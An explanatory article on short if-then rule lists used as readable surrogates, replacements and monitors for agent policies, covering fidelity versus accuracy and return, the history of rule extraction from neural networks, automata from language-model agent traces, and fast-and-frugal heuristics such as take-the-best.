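# Short rule lists as surrogates and monitors for agent policies

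## Rule lists, agent policies and what the one can do for the other

A rule list is an ordered set of if-then rules. The first rule whose condition holds decides the outcome, and a default rule at the end decides every case that no earlier rule covers. Researchers fit short rule lists to the recorded behaviour of artificial agents because the agents themselves are usually too complex to read. A neural network's behaviour depends on thousands to billions of numerical weights, and a single weight rarely means anything by itself. A four-line rule list is easy to read, but it is less clear whether it can accurately describe the network's behaviour. The answer depends largely on what the list is for.

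### Agents and their policies

An agent is a program, or a machine controlled by one, that acts step by step in an environment. At each step, the agent takes an action, and the environment moves from its current state to a new one and returns a number, the reward. The agent's policy maps what it observes to what it does. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) distinguishes deterministic policies, which give one action for each state, from stochastic ones, which give each action a probability. An agent often has only partial information about the state, so its policy works from an observation, such as a camera image or a set of sensor readings.

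The usual measure of a policy is its return, the total reward it collects in its task. Many definitions discount later rewards. Bewley's *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box* multiplies a reward *k* steps ahead by γ^k, where γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 three steps ahead adds 7.29 to the return. Reinforcement learning searches by trial and error for a policy with a high return. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network represents the policy.

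A language-model agent fits the same description. Its observation is the context, which consists of the instructions, the conversation so far and the results of earlier steps. Its action is a message to the user or a tool call, such as a database query or an edit to a file. A trace is the record of one run, with observations and actions in order. Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, reduced each message in such traces to a single symbol, for instance the name of the function that the agent called. Across twelve public datasets this left between 6 and 42 distinct symbols. These agents therefore have few distinct actions, at least when most of what they pass to a function is ignored, but their observations vary far more because a context can hold almost any text.

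### A warehouse robot in four lines

*Learning Decision Lists* (Rivest, 1987) introduced rule lists under the name "decision lists". A list is a sequence of pairs (f₁, v₁), …, (fᵣ, vᵣ), where each f is a condition, or several conditions joined by "and", and each v is an outcome. The last f is always true. The outcome for a case x is the v paired with the first f that is true of x. Rivest treated only yes-or-no outcomes, but the definition also works for any number of actions.

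*Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of a rule list that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend within two years. It predicts yes for men aged 18 to 20, then yes for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, then yes for anyone with more than three priors, and otherwise no. The list has length three under the paper's convention, which does not count the default.

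An invented warehouse robot will serve as the running example. It carries goods between shelves, and its log holds 10,000 recorded states with the action it took in each. This rule list describes its policy:

| Line | Condition | Action | States decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 | an obstacle is within half a metre | emergency stop | 50 |
| Rule 2 | a person is within three metres | yield | 300 |
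| Rule 3 | the battery is below 20% | go to charge | 200 |
| Default | none of the above | carry on | 9,450 |

The three conditions use a vocabulary of three features: distance to the nearest obstacle, distance to the nearest person, and battery level. A rule can use only features in the vocabulary, so if the robot also slowed down on wet floors, no list over these features could express that.

Rivest described a decision list as a general pattern with exceptions, where the exceptions come first. The robot's general pattern is to carry on, and this default covers 94.5% of the log, so everything a safety engineer would care about is in the remaining 5.5%. Molnar notes in the textbook chapter *Decision Rules* that the default often predicts the most frequent class among the cases left over.

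### Sets, trees and automata

The order of the rules affects what the robot does. A person standing 40 centimetres away satisfies both Rule 1 and Rule 2, and the robot stops because Rule 1 comes first. If the charging rule were at the top, a robot with a low battery would set off for the charger even with someone standing in front of it.

In an unordered rule set, also called a decision set, each rule applies independently of the others. The charging rule would have to state its own exceptions: if the battery is below 20%, and no person is within three metres, and no obstacle is within half a metre, go to charge. Otherwise two rules can apply at once, and the set needs a way to break the tie. It also needs a default for cases that no rule covers. In *Interpretable Decision Sets*, Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec (2016) reported that the default or the tie-break decided between 14% and 22% of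 cases in their experiments.

They still prefer sets, because the meaning of a rule in a list depends on the rules before it. To apply the tenth rule correctly, a reader has to remember that the first nine did not hold. In their user study, people answered questions about a model 17% more accurately and 22% faster when they had a set instead of a list. When asked to describe a class in writing, participants mostly gave unordered conditions, which is right for a set but wrong for a list. The sets in the wider experiments also had up to 62% fewer rules than the lists, so order may not explain the whole difference. Keeping track of earlier rules is easy in a list of three but gets harder with each rule added, which is one reason to require short lists.

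A decision tree is a branching series of tests that ends in leaves, each with an outcome. Either answer to a test can lead to another test. In a rule list, a "yes" always leads to an outcome and only a "no" can lead to another test, so the robot's list is a lopsided tree with three tests and four leaves. Psychologists who study quick human decisions use a similar model, the fast-and-frugal tree. Rivest noted that a list has a simpler shape than a tree, but each of its steps can be more complicated because a rule may join several conditions.

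Any decision tree can be converted into a rule list. Each path from the top of the tree to a leaf becomes a rule that joins the tests along the path with "and" and gives the leaf's outcome. Each case fits exactly one path, so the rules can go in any order, and the default can replace all the rules for one chosen outcome. Rivest used this construction to prove that lists with at most *k* conditions per rule can express every yes-or-no tree of depth *k*, and some functions that no such tree can.

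The trouble is length. A full tree of depth four has 16 leaves. At depth ten it has 1,024, and each path contains ten tests. Some of that bulk is an accident of the tree form. Suppose an alarm must sound when A and B both hold, or when C and D both hold. A rule list needs two rules and a default. A tree that tests A first has to repeat the whole test for C and D, once where A fails and again where A holds but B does not, so three of its leaves sound the alarm and the conversion gives three rules:

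- if A and B, alarm;
- if A and not B and C and D, alarm;
- if not A and C and D, alarm.

Each additional pair of conditions roughly doubles the number of alarm leaves in the tree. With ten pairs, a tree that tests the pairs in turn has 1,023 alarm leaves, although ten rules could cover the same cases.

This kind of bulk can be removed. Quinlan (1987), in *Generating Production Rules from Decision Trees*, turned trees into rules, generalized each rule, then refined the collection as a whole. The result was usually simpler than the original tree and more accurate on new cases. Cendrowska (1987) blamed the tree-building method, which often forces a user to supply irrelevant information, and proposed an algorithm that learns separate rules from the start. Neither method helps when the behaviour itself has a thousand distinct cases.

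Unlike all of these, a finite-state automaton has memory. It consists of a set of internal states (distinct from the states of the environment), an alphabet of symbols, and a transition function that gives the next internal state for each pair of current internal state and incoming symbol. A rule list's output depends only on the present observation. If the robot's charging dock did not hold it until the battery was full, the list above would send the robot back to work as soon as the charge reached 20%. An automaton could stay in a "charging" state until the battery was full. A rule list can do the same only if somebody adds a feature about the past, such as the robot's previous action, to its vocabulary.

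Modelling an agent's behaviour sometimes takes little memory. Cho and colleagues extracted automata by building a branching record of every observed sequence and then merging all the points that the agent reached by the same activity. If a coding agent searches, edits, searches again and executes, the two searches become one state, with an arrow to "edit" and another to "execute". The finished automaton therefore has one state per activity plus a starting state (between 7 and 43 states in their data) and stores only the agent's last activity. Knowing that activity removed 51–68% of the uncertainty (measured as entropy) about the next one. A rule with the condition "the last action was a search" uses the same information.

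### Three uses for the same list

The robot's four lines could do three different jobs.

A rule list used as a surrogate describes the policy while the policy stays in use. It succeeds if it has high fidelity, meaning that it chooses the same action as the policy in nearly all of a stated set of states. A list used as a replacement controls the robot itself, and it succeeds if its return is as high as the task requires. When the list is used as a monitor, a program compares the robot's actions with the list and raises an alarm when they break it. The monitor succeeds if it catches the runs that matter while its false-alarm rate, the share of harmless runs that it flags, stays low enough for people to keep responding.

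A rule list can work well as a policy but poorly as a description of the network. If the network sometimes fails to yield and the list always yields, the list may be the better driver, but an inspector who reads it would miss the network's fault.

### From neural networks to language-model agents

Researchers were extracting rules from opaque models before deep learning. In the early 1990s the models were small neural networks that sorted cases into classes, and the first difficulty was the number of rules. Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, tested a standard method on two problems of recognizing features in DNA sequences. The method searched for combinations of inputs that were enough to switch on a unit of the network. Even with a cap on the number of combinations extracted per unit, it returned 322 rules for one problem and 364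 for the other. Their own method grouped inputs of similar weight and wrote rules of the form "if at least M of these N conditions hold". It needed far fewer rules and agreed with the networks on 99% and 93% of the training examples. These high totals came from the cases that the networks got right. Where a network had made a mistake, the rules reproduced its answer only 10% of the time on the first problem and 31% on the second.

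Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, then introduced TREPAN, an algorithm that treats the network as a black box. It generates new inputs, has the network classify them, and grows a decision tree from the results, first expanding the branch where the tree's fidelity to the network can improve most. On four problems, the trees averaged between 9 and 12 internal tests and matched the network on 86–96% of held-out cases. The same approach works on any system that can be queried, including an agent's policy. Thrun, in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, had meanwhile applied rule extraction to a robot arm.

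By the middle of the decade there were enough methods to need a common yardstick, and Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, supplied the one that stuck. It has four criteria:

- fidelity, the degree to which the rules give the same outputs as the network;
- accuracy, how well the rules do on unseen cases of the underlying task;
- consistency, whether the rules stay much the same when the training conditions vary, for example with a different sample of the data;
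- comprehensibility, how easily a person can read and understand the rules, often measured by the number of rules and of conditions in each.

Accuracy cannot be used unchanged for agents, because nobody has a list of the correct action for every state of a warehouse. Bewley uses the expected return instead.

Interest returned once deep reinforcement learning had produced policies that worked but that nobody could read. Saulières reviewed more than 250 papers on explaining such agents, published up to 2024. Twelve of them present methods that learn a policy directly as rules. Among the surrogates fitted to an existing policy, Saulières counted 17 decision trees, nine graphs and only two sets of if-then rules. There is therefore little evidence on surrogates explicitly called rule lists, and much of what is known comes from trees, which can be converted into lists, though this adds length,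 as described above.

The most recent work studies language-model agents. Researchers often have no reward signal and no access to the weights of these agents, but they have plenty of traces. Cho and colleagues built each of their automata from traces alone, including failed runs, in under a second on one processor core. They used the automata to predict an agent's next step and to flag runs that were heading for failure.

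## Choosing the goal: describing the agent or replacing it

Fidelity and accuracy, two of the four criteria in the 1995 survey by Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, conflict whenever the network makes a mistake. Rules meant to describe the network need to copy the mistake, which lowers their accuracy, while rules meant to replace the network need to correct it, which lowers their fidelity.

### Copying a mistake or correcting it

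Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, met this conflict in his own work. With one setting, an algorithm that he had helped to develop produced rules with high fidelity and moderate accuracy. With another setting it produced the reverse. The survey's criteria gave him no reason to prefer either. He defined the two measures over a set of test cases:

- fidelity = 1 − Prob[f_R(x) ≠ f_N(x)]
- accuracy = 1 − Prob[f_R(x) ≠ h(x)]

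Here f_R(x) is the rules' answer for case x, f_N(x) is the network's answer, and h(x) is the correct answer. Suppose we add a test case t that the network gets wrong, so f_N(t) ≠ h(t). The rules' accuracy falls if they give the network's answer, and their fidelity falls if they give the correct one. With more than two possible answers, the rules can also give an answer that matches neither, which lowers both accuracy and fidelity.

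Suppose the warehouse robot's network failed to yield in 20 of the 300 logged states that Rule 2 decides, the 20 in which the person was standing still. An engineer checks the log by hand and judges that the robot should have yielded in all 300 states but made no other mistakes. The four-line list yields in all 300. It matches the engineer's judgment in all 10,000 logged states, so its accuracy is 100%, but it matches the network in 9,980, so its fidelity is 99.8%.

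If the vocabulary includes whether a person is moving, the list can have an extra rule just above Rule 2: if a person within three metres is standing still, carry on. The longer list has a fidelity of 100% and an accuracy of 99.8%. A safety inspector needs this version because the fault is visible in one line, but it would be a bad idea to let it drive the robot.

No rule list can score 100% on both fidelity and accuracy if the network makes mistakes. If the network is wrong in a share *e* of cases, the two measures add up to at most 2 − *e*, because in those cases the rules cannot match both the network and the correct answer. This conflict hardly matters when the list disagrees with the network much more often than the network is wrong. Suppose a list disagrees with a network in 10% of cases, and the network is wrong in only 2%. Then in at least 8% of cases the list disagrees with a network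 that is right, and better rules for those cases would raise both measures. A short, crude list usually has many such cases. The conflict becomes serious when the rules are already good or the network is often wrong.

Zhou concluded that researchers had confused two goals. Some wanted an accurate, readable system and used the network as a tool for building it. Zhou called this rule extraction *using* neural networks and dropped fidelity from its criteria. Others wanted to understand how a trained network works. He called this rule extraction *for* neural networks, and here he dropped accuracy instead. He added that rules more accurate than the network are undesirable for this purpose, since they cannot show how the network works. Many researchers had found that their extracted rules did better on new cases than the network. Forcing such rules to 100% fidelity would lower their accuracy to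 that of the network.

Towell and Shavlik's rules for DNA sequences seldom reproduced their networks' mistakes. This gave the rules an advantage over the networks as replacements, but as descriptions they revealed little about where the networks went wrong.

### Fidelity over which states?

Bewley applied Zhou's argument to agents, replacing accuracy with return. Agents add a complication because their actions affect which states they meet next. If a rule list controls the robot and makes one turn that the network would not, the robot may enter an aisle that the network never uses, and later differences can take it further away. Researchers call this drift covariate shift. Fidelity therefore depends on whether one measures it on the states the network visits or the states the rule list visits.

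Suppose the list matches the network in 99% of the logged states, but at one junction it sends the robot into a side aisle that the network avoids. With the list in control, the robot spends half its time in that aisle, where the list and the network agree only half the time. Fidelity over the states the list leads to is then 0.5 × 99% + 0.5 × 50%, or 74.5%. Some sampling methods reduce this drift by collecting training data from the states the rules reach.

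The two figures also require different data. A log of the agent's behaviour is enough to compute fidelity on the agent's own states. Computing it on the states that the rules lead to requires running the list in the environment or a simulator and querying the network for its action at every step. This is impossible if only traces are available, as is often the case with language-model agents.

Bewley's remaining version of fidelity uses only selected states, such as those that strongly affect the return or bear on a particular question about the agent. For example, an inspector might count only the states with a person nearby. Selecting states also helps with rare actions, which an average over all states can hide.

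Return is separate from all three. Without Rule 3, the robot's list would lose only two percentage points of fidelity on the log, but the robot would eventually stop in an aisle with a flat battery. If "carry on" were two actions, one for each of two equally long routes, a list that chose a different route from the agent in 3,000 of the 10,000 states would lose 30 points of fidelity but no return. Equal return is therefore weak evidence of similar behaviour.

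| Question | Measure |
|---|---|
| What does the agent normally do? | Fidelity on the states the agent visits |
| Would the rules and the agent still agree if the rules were in control? | Fidelity on the states the rules lead to |
| What does the agent do near people, or just before an accident? | Fidelity on chosen states |
| How well would the rules do the job? | Return |
| Would the rules do the job about as well, or as badly, as the agent? | Difference in return |

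A list can have the same average return as the agent while doing better from some starting points and worse from others. Dahlin, Kalagarla and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with this by starting the network and its surrogate from the same set of states and comparing their returns from each one. They took the root mean square of the differences and divided it by the surrogate's largest absolute return.

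Bewley also discusses a stricter measure that compares how often each combination of state and action occurs under the two policies. A perfect match would mean that the policies were identical. A short rule list will rarely get close to that, and a closer but still imperfect match may improve neither fidelity nor return.

A fair test of fidelity compares the actions that the agent and its surrogate choose in the same state. Nageshrao, Costa and Filev (2019) extracted rules from a controller that makes a car follow the car ahead, then compared the actions of the rules and the controller over time. Bewley objects that the two policies will have drifted into different states, so a difference in their actions at a given moment may only reflect that drift.

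### How far the measures come apart in practice

If a surrogate matched its policy in every state that either could reach, the two would collect the same return. When fidelity is nearly perfect, it can be a good guide to return. Dahlin and colleagues trained decision trees to imitate networks that drove a simulated racing car from images. On single tracks, trees at least 16 levels deep matched the networks almost perfectly on held-out images and also matched their return. The team also tried kernel machines, which decide by comparing a new case with stored examples. The kernel machines with a fidelity of roughly 60% or less could not drive at all.

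This setup makes high fidelity easier to reach, though. The car started from the same point in every episode, and the held-out images came from the same episodes as the training images, so the two sets probably looked very much alike. Trees of that depth are also much more complex than a short rule list.

On a simpler task, balancing a pole on a moving cart, the same team measured fidelity over an evenly spaced grid of states. For one of their two kinds of tree, they found no clear relation between fidelity and return. They attribute this to the many states in the grid that a good controller rarely reaches. Each episode started with the pole almost upright and the cart near the centre, but the grid extended to the angles and positions at which an episode ends.

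Coppens, Efthymiadis and colleagues (2019) trained soft decision trees to imitate a network that played a Mario game. In a soft (or fuzzy) tree, each branching point combines all the inputs and gives a probability for each direction. Bewley reports that the trees' return levelled off about 30% below the network's, and that adding a seventh level doubled the tree's size without any gain. Bewley sees this as a clear illustration that training for fidelity differs from training for return. That may be right, but Bewley gives no fidelity figures for these trees, so their fidelity may have levelled off too.

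In *Modelling Agent Policies with Interpretable Imitation Learning*, Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2020) fitted trees to two hand-written driving controllers and then let the trees drive in simulated traffic. Bewley later wrote that medium-sized trees were about twice as good at avoiding crashes as the largest ones, even though the largest had a fidelity of over 99.9% on unseen states. The original paper suggests that a tree with fewer leaves may drive more smoothly because it changes its acceleration less often.

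The "twice" needs some caution. Fidelity to one of the two controllers never rose above about 97.5%, so the 99.9% must refer to the other, which was itself a decision tree with 39 leaves. Over 100 episodes, the trees that imitated it averaged only one or two failures, counting traffic jams as well as collisions. Very high fidelity did not bring the safest driving, but the numbers are too small to show how large the effect is.

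*Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian and Zhao, 2026) reports gaps in both directions. SILVER, a 2025 method by Li, Siddique and Cao, looks for states on the boundary between two actions and fits a simple model to them. It worked for agents with two possible actions. Qian and Zhao extended it to Atari games with more actions by labelling each boundary state with the action the network takes there.

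In MsPacman, a logistic regression (a model that adds up weighted features to give each action a probability) had 82.9% fidelity to its network but played poorly. In RoadRunner, a decision tree matched its network in only 54.7% of states but played slightly better than the network. This is not a controlled comparison, because the games, the kinds of surrogate and the algorithms used to train the networks all differed. The surrogates also had very little to learn from, since the method finds one boundary state for each pair of actions, or 36 states for the nine actions of MsPacman and 153 for the 18 of RoadRunner.

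*ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026), a follow-up by the same two researchers and a co-author, removed this weakness by fitting the surrogates to all the states that each network visited. The results improved, with trees matching the return of two of the three networks almost exactly in MsPacman and achieving 98.9% and 102.7% of their return in RoadRunner. The third network took the same action in every state of both games, so any surrogate could copy it perfectly and the comparison is uninformative.

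Even so, fidelity and return still came apart in a third environment, LunarLander, where the agent has to land a spacecraft softly. For one network, the results were as follows:

| Surrogate | Fidelity | Return, as a share of the network's |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 78.0% | 45.6% |
| Logistic regression | 73.0% | 198.4% |

This is better evidence than the Atari pair because both surrogates learned from the same network and the same states. The tree was more faithful to the network but collected less than a quarter of the other surrogate's return. The network was one of the study's weaker landers, which helps explain how a surrogate could double its score.

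After this result, Qian and colleagues made return their primary measure and fidelity a secondary one. That is the right choice for a replacement, but their stated aim is to interpret the networks. A surrogate that lands twice as well as the network is doing something different, so studying it would reveal little about why the network lands badly. They also measured fidelity and return on full-sized trees, not on the three-level versions printed in the paper for readability, so the scores may not hold for short rules.

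Sometimes the gap comes from the extraction method. VIPER (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) is a widely used method for turning a network's policy into a decision tree. *Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Chen and Tan, 2023) examines the loss that VIPER minimizes. The loss is zero when the tree and the network choose the same action in state s, and V(s) − min Q(s, a) when they differ. V(s) is the return the network can expect from s onwards, and Q(s, a) is the return if it takes action a first, so the loss is how much return the worst action in that state would lose. Where all actions lead to much the same return, disagreeing with the network adds almost nothing to the tree's loss. This makes sense for a replacement, but a description produced this way can be wrong in many states. In one task in the strategy game StarCraft II, VIPER's trees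 successfully explained the agent's action only about 40% of the time.

Liu and colleagues added a penalty to the reward, proportional to the squared difference between the two policies' action probabilities. They report that their trees beat VIPER's on both performance and agreement. This result need not contradict Bewley, who holds that there is no coherent halfway point between describing the agent and replacing it. A surrogate that explains the agent only 40% of the time can improve a great deal before its designers have to choose between copying the agent's mistakes and correcting them.

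### Is the opaque model needed at all?

Rudin (2019) questioned the whole practice in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She argues that an explanation with perfect fidelity would be equivalent to the model, so people could use it instead. An explanation with lower fidelity is wrong about some cases, and the people concerned get a false account of how the model reached its decision. She also disputes the common belief that readable models have to be less accurate. When the data consist of meaningful features, a carefully built simple model often does about as well as a complex one.

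For the warehouse robot, she would advise skipping the network, writing or learning a short rule list, and testing how well the robot works with it. Zhou had made a similar point about classifiers, arguing that if another technique is more accurate than a neural network on some problem, people should use that technique.

Some evidence from agents supports this. *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents DTPO, a method that optimizes a decision tree for return. In several environments, the best of six training runs produced a tree that performed as well as neural networks, sometimes with as few as eight leaves. In a larger comparison with at most 16 leaves per tree, DTPO or VIPER outperformed both neural methods in 4 of 17 environments. In the other 13, at least one neural method did as well as the trees or better. A small tree is therefore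 worth trying before assuming that the job needs a network, although the tree will often perform worse.

Rudin's advice doesn't help much when the agent is already in use, because an inspector or a customer usually can't replace the robot's network. Even if someone else has a rule list with the same return, the inspector can't learn from it whether this network yields to people standing still. Bewley treats the study of existing agents as a research direction in its own right. The surrogate is then a scientific instrument for finding the agent's flaws and biases, and nobody needs to deploy it or measure its return.

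This reply does not answer Rudin's point about false explanations, since a surrogate with 98% fidelity still misdescribes the agent in 2% of states. These errors do less harm if readers know which states they occur in. Bewley asks researchers to make a surrogate's uncertainties explicit. This is fairly easy while the agent is in use, because a program can run the surrogate alongside it and mark every state where their actions differ. The marked states are often worth a closer look anyway.

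Rudin's argument is strongest before an agent is deployed, while the designers can still choose a readable policy, and when the useful features are few and clear. It is weaker for a language-model agent that has to handle free text, because there may be no short rule list that can perform the task.

### From purpose to measure

The choice of measure can follow from a few questions, which are best settled before anyone fits a rule.

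1. Will the complex policy stay in use? If not, the list is a replacement. Judge it by its return when it is in control, and count unacceptable events such as collisions separately, because a good average return can hide them. Fidelity may help during training but should not decide which list wins.
2. If the policy stays, what does the reader want to know about it? For its ordinary conduct, use fidelity on the states that the agent visits. For its conduct in particular situations, collect enough of those states and report fidelity on them separately. Do not count a higher return than the agent's in the list's favour.
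3. Will the list stand in for the agent in a simulation, for example to predict how 50 such robots would share a warehouse? Then it has to stay close to the agent over long runs. Use fidelity on the states that the rules lead to, together with the difference in return.
4. Will the list serve as a monitor? Fidelity on harmless runs is a useful first check, since every disagreement there is a possible false alarm. The final judgement depends on the share of harmful runs that the monitor catches and on its false-alarm rate.

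In the LunarLander example, an engineer who needs a controller should use the logistic regression, which landed far better. Someone investigating the original network should start with the tree, although it gives the wrong action in 22% of states and the one-page version may well do worse.

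## When a few rules can be enough: heuristics against optimization

A short rule list ignores most of what an agent can observe. The warehouse robot's four lines use three features and ignore the rest of what its sensors record. Psychologists and decision theorists have long argued about what people lose when they decide this way. The leading decision theorists Keeney and Raiffa thought a rule that lets the most important consideration settle the matter "will rarely pass a test of reasonableness".

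Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, quote this verdict and reject it. They argue that a rule that ignores some of the information can predict better than a model that uses all of it, even when gathering and processing that information takes no time or effort. This is a stronger claim than the usual defence of simple rules, which was that they save time and effort but lose some accuracy.

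### Take-the-best, tallying and fast-and-frugal trees

A heuristic, in this debate, is an exactly specified procedure that ignores part of the available information. Psychologists call the features it consults cues.

Take-the-best chooses between two options, for example when someone has to say which of two cities is larger:

1. Order the cues by validity. If a cue gave C correct and W wrong answers in past comparisons where it favoured one option, its validity is C/(C + W).
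2. Go through the cues in that order until one of them favours an option.
3. Choose that option and ignore the remaining cues. If no cue separates the two options, guess.

This is already a rule list, with two rules per cue and guessing as the default. If the best cue is whether a city has a team in the top football league, the list begins "if only city A has a team, choose A; if only city B has a team, choose B".

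Tallying uses all the cues and weights them equally. Between two options, it picks the one with more cues in its favour. For a single case, it answers yes if at least *k* of *n* cues are positive. Wang, Luan and Gigerenzer (2022), in *Modeling fast-and-frugal heuristics*, give the example of Allan Lichtman's "Keys to the White House", 13 true-or-false statements about the party in power. Lichtman predicts that the party will win the next presidential election if at least eight are true.

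A fast-and-frugal tree sorts cases into two classes, or chooses between two actions. With *m* cues it has *m* + 1 exits: one after each cue except the last, which has two. Todd and Gigerenzer (2000), in *Précis of Simple heuristics that make us smart*, show a tree for heart-attack patients that Breiman and colleagues had designed. Written as a rule list, it reads:

- if the lowest systolic blood pressure in the first 24 hours is not above 91, high risk;
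- if the patient is not older than 62.5, low risk;
- if the patient has sinus tachycardia (a fast heartbeat), high risk;
- otherwise, low risk.

The same translation works for any fast-and-frugal tree. Each cue becomes a rule with one condition, and the second exit of the last cue becomes the default.

The order of the outcomes matters as well as the order of the cues. Suppose the second rule classified every patient over 62.5 as "high risk" and left the younger ones to the third rule. The tree would then miss fewer heart attacks but raise more false alarms. With a fixed order of *m* cues, there are 2^(*m*−1) ways to arrange the outcomes, or four for three cues. Wang and colleagues report a proof that, other things being equal, a tree whose earlier exits raise the alarm is always more biased toward raising it.

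Some of these trees are surrogates for people. Wang and colleagues describe one with three cues that models how London magistrates decide on bail. Others are meant to replace a person's judgment, as in the heart-attack case.

### Less information, better predictions

In 1999 Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein compared simple heuristics with multiple regression, which gives each cue the weight that best fits the data. They used 20 datasets from psychology, biology, economics and other fields. Every task was a comparison of two objects, such as which of two Chicago high schools has the higher dropout rate. Todd and Gigerenzer give the averages:

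| Method | Cues looked up | Correct on the data used for fitting | Correct on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Tallying | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |
| Minimalist | 2.2 | 69% | 65% |

Regression fitted the known data best but lost nine percentage points of accuracy on new data, while each heuristic lost four. Gigerenzer and Brighton recall asking audiences of experienced decision theorists to guess the result beforehand. The theorists expected take-the-best to finish five to ten points behind regression, and none guessed that it would win.

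Minimalist, in the last row, is take-the-best with the cues in random order. It also decides on a single reason, but it does six points worse. Much of the success of take-the-best therefore comes from a good cue order, which it has to learn from data.

Gigerenzer and Brighton explain the result with a standard formula from statistics:

total error = bias² + variance + noise

If we fit the same kind of model many times, each time to a different sample from the same source, bias is the difference between the average of the fitted models and the truth. Variance measures how much the individual models scatter around their average. Noise is the part of the error that no model can remove. A flexible model has low bias because it can take almost any shape, but its variance is high because it also fits the random variation in each sample.

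They illustrate this with temperatures. They fixed a cubic curve as the "true" yearly pattern, drew samples of 30 noisy observations from it, and fitted polynomials of different degrees to the samples. Straight lines and quadratics are biased because they cannot follow a cubic curve. Polynomials of degree three or more are unbiased, but prediction error rose with each further degree. The quadratic, though biased, predicted better than the polynomial of degree ten.

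Take-the-best has no advantage in bias, since nearly all of its rivals can reproduce any pattern of choices that it can. If it outperforms them, it must be because its variance is lower. It ignores how the cues depend on each other, so it has less to estimate and therefore less room for error.

A simpler heuristic can predict worse than a more complex one. Gigerenzer and Brighton compared take-the-best with a "greedy" version that re-estimates each cue's validity among the cases that earlier cues left undecided. The greedy version predicted better in an artificial environment where take-the-best has no bias. Take-the-best predicted better in another environment, where every cue was as closely related to the answer as possible. Variance accounted for nearly all of the difference in both environments.

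The argument applies only partly to agents. Variance is a problem when data are scarce or noisy, as when someone learns a replacement from a few trials or a monitor from a few dozen traces. An engineer who can query a deterministic network as often as necessary has no noise and can reduce variance by sampling more states. More data will not remove the bias that arises when a short list cannot express what the network does.

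### When later cues cannot change the answer

Ignoring cues sometimes doesn't change the decision. Suppose the robot has to choose between two aisles. An ideal controller adds up points for each aisle: 8 if it is clear of people, 4 if it is the shorter one, 2 if its floor is smooth and 1 if it ends near the charger. Aisle A has only the first of these advantages and scores 8. Aisle B has the other three and scores 4 + 2 + 1 = 7, so the controller chooses A. Take-the-best also chooses A, after checking only whether each aisle is clear of people.

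The same holds for every pair of aisles, because each weight is larger than the sum of the weights after it (8 > 7, 4 > 3 and 2 > 1). If both aisles are clear, their 8 points cancel, and the next cue that differs determines the choice in the same way. Researchers call such weights noncompensatory. With weights of 8, 6, 4 and 2, aisle B would have the higher score, 12, and take-the-best would choose the wrong aisle.

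The guarantee also requires yes-or-no cues. If the first cue were the share of the aisle free of people, and it were 60% for A and 50% for B, A's lead would be worth only 0.8 points. B could easily make up for that by being shorter.

Two further conditions depend on the options being compared. The first is dominance. Option A dominates option B if it is at least as good on every cue and better on at least one. Any weighted sum with positive weights then ranks A higher, as do tallying and take-the-best with its cues in any order. Recognizing dominance requires knowing only whether each cue counts for or against an option.

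Cumulative dominance is weaker and therefore more common. Şimşek, in *Linear Decision Rule as Aspiration for Simple Decision Heuristics*, explains it with two piles of coins:

| | One-dollar coins | Fifty-cent coins | Ten-cent coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pile A | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Pile B | 3 | 5 | 1 |

A does not dominate B, because B has more fifty-cent coins. But the running totals, starting with the most valuable coin, are 6, 10 and 12 for A against 3, 8 and 9 for B. A is ahead at every stage, so it must be worth more. A little algebra shows why. If Δ₁, Δ₂ and Δ₃ are the differences between the piles and w₁, w₂ and w₃ the values of the coins, then

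w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂ + w₃Δ₃ = (w₁ − w₂)Δ₁ + (w₂ − w₃)(Δ₁ + Δ₂) + w₃(Δ₁ + Δ₂ + Δ₃)

When the weights are positive and decreasing, every factor that multiplies a running total is positive. Here the sum is 0.5 × 3 + 0.4 × 2 + 0.1 × 3 = 2.60 dollars, which is the difference in value between the piles. Someone who knew only the order of the coins' values could still pick the right pile.

*Ecological rationality and economics* (Ortmann and Spiliopoulos, 2023) points out that these conditions are sufficient but not necessary. A simple rule can agree with a weighted sum even when none of them holds.

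### How often the conditions hold

Şimşek measured this in 51 datasets on subjects from ecology to sports, each with 12 to 601 objects and 3 to 21 attributes. The benchmark was a linear rule fitted by regularized regression, which penalizes large weights and so reduces variance. The one-cue rule took the direction and order of its cues from that linear rule. Şimşek ran everything twice, once with the original numbers and once with each numerical attribute split at the median into a yes-or-no cue.

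| In the median dataset | Original numbers | Yes-or-no cues |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which one object dominates or the two tie | 16% | 54% |
| Pairs with cumulative dominance or a tie | 62% | 89% |
| Pairs in which the first cue that differs gives the linear rule's choice | 85% | 96% |
| Accuracy of the one-cue rule, relative to the linear rule | 96% | almost 100% |

Noncompensatory weights were rare. In 32 of the 51 datasets, fewer than 1% of the fitted linear rules had them. Yet the first cue that differed between two options nearly always favored the same option as the full weighted sum. Later cues can reverse that choice only if enough of them favor the other option, which seldom happens when cues overlap in what they measure.

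Two details weaken the result's support for simple rules. Turning numbers into yes-or-no cues lowered the linear rule's average accuracy from 79% to 74%, so a one-cue rule that matches it on the simplified data is matching a less accurate version of the linear rule. Results also varied widely around the median. With the original numbers, the one-cue rule did better than the linear rule in some datasets but reached only about half its accuracy in the worst one.

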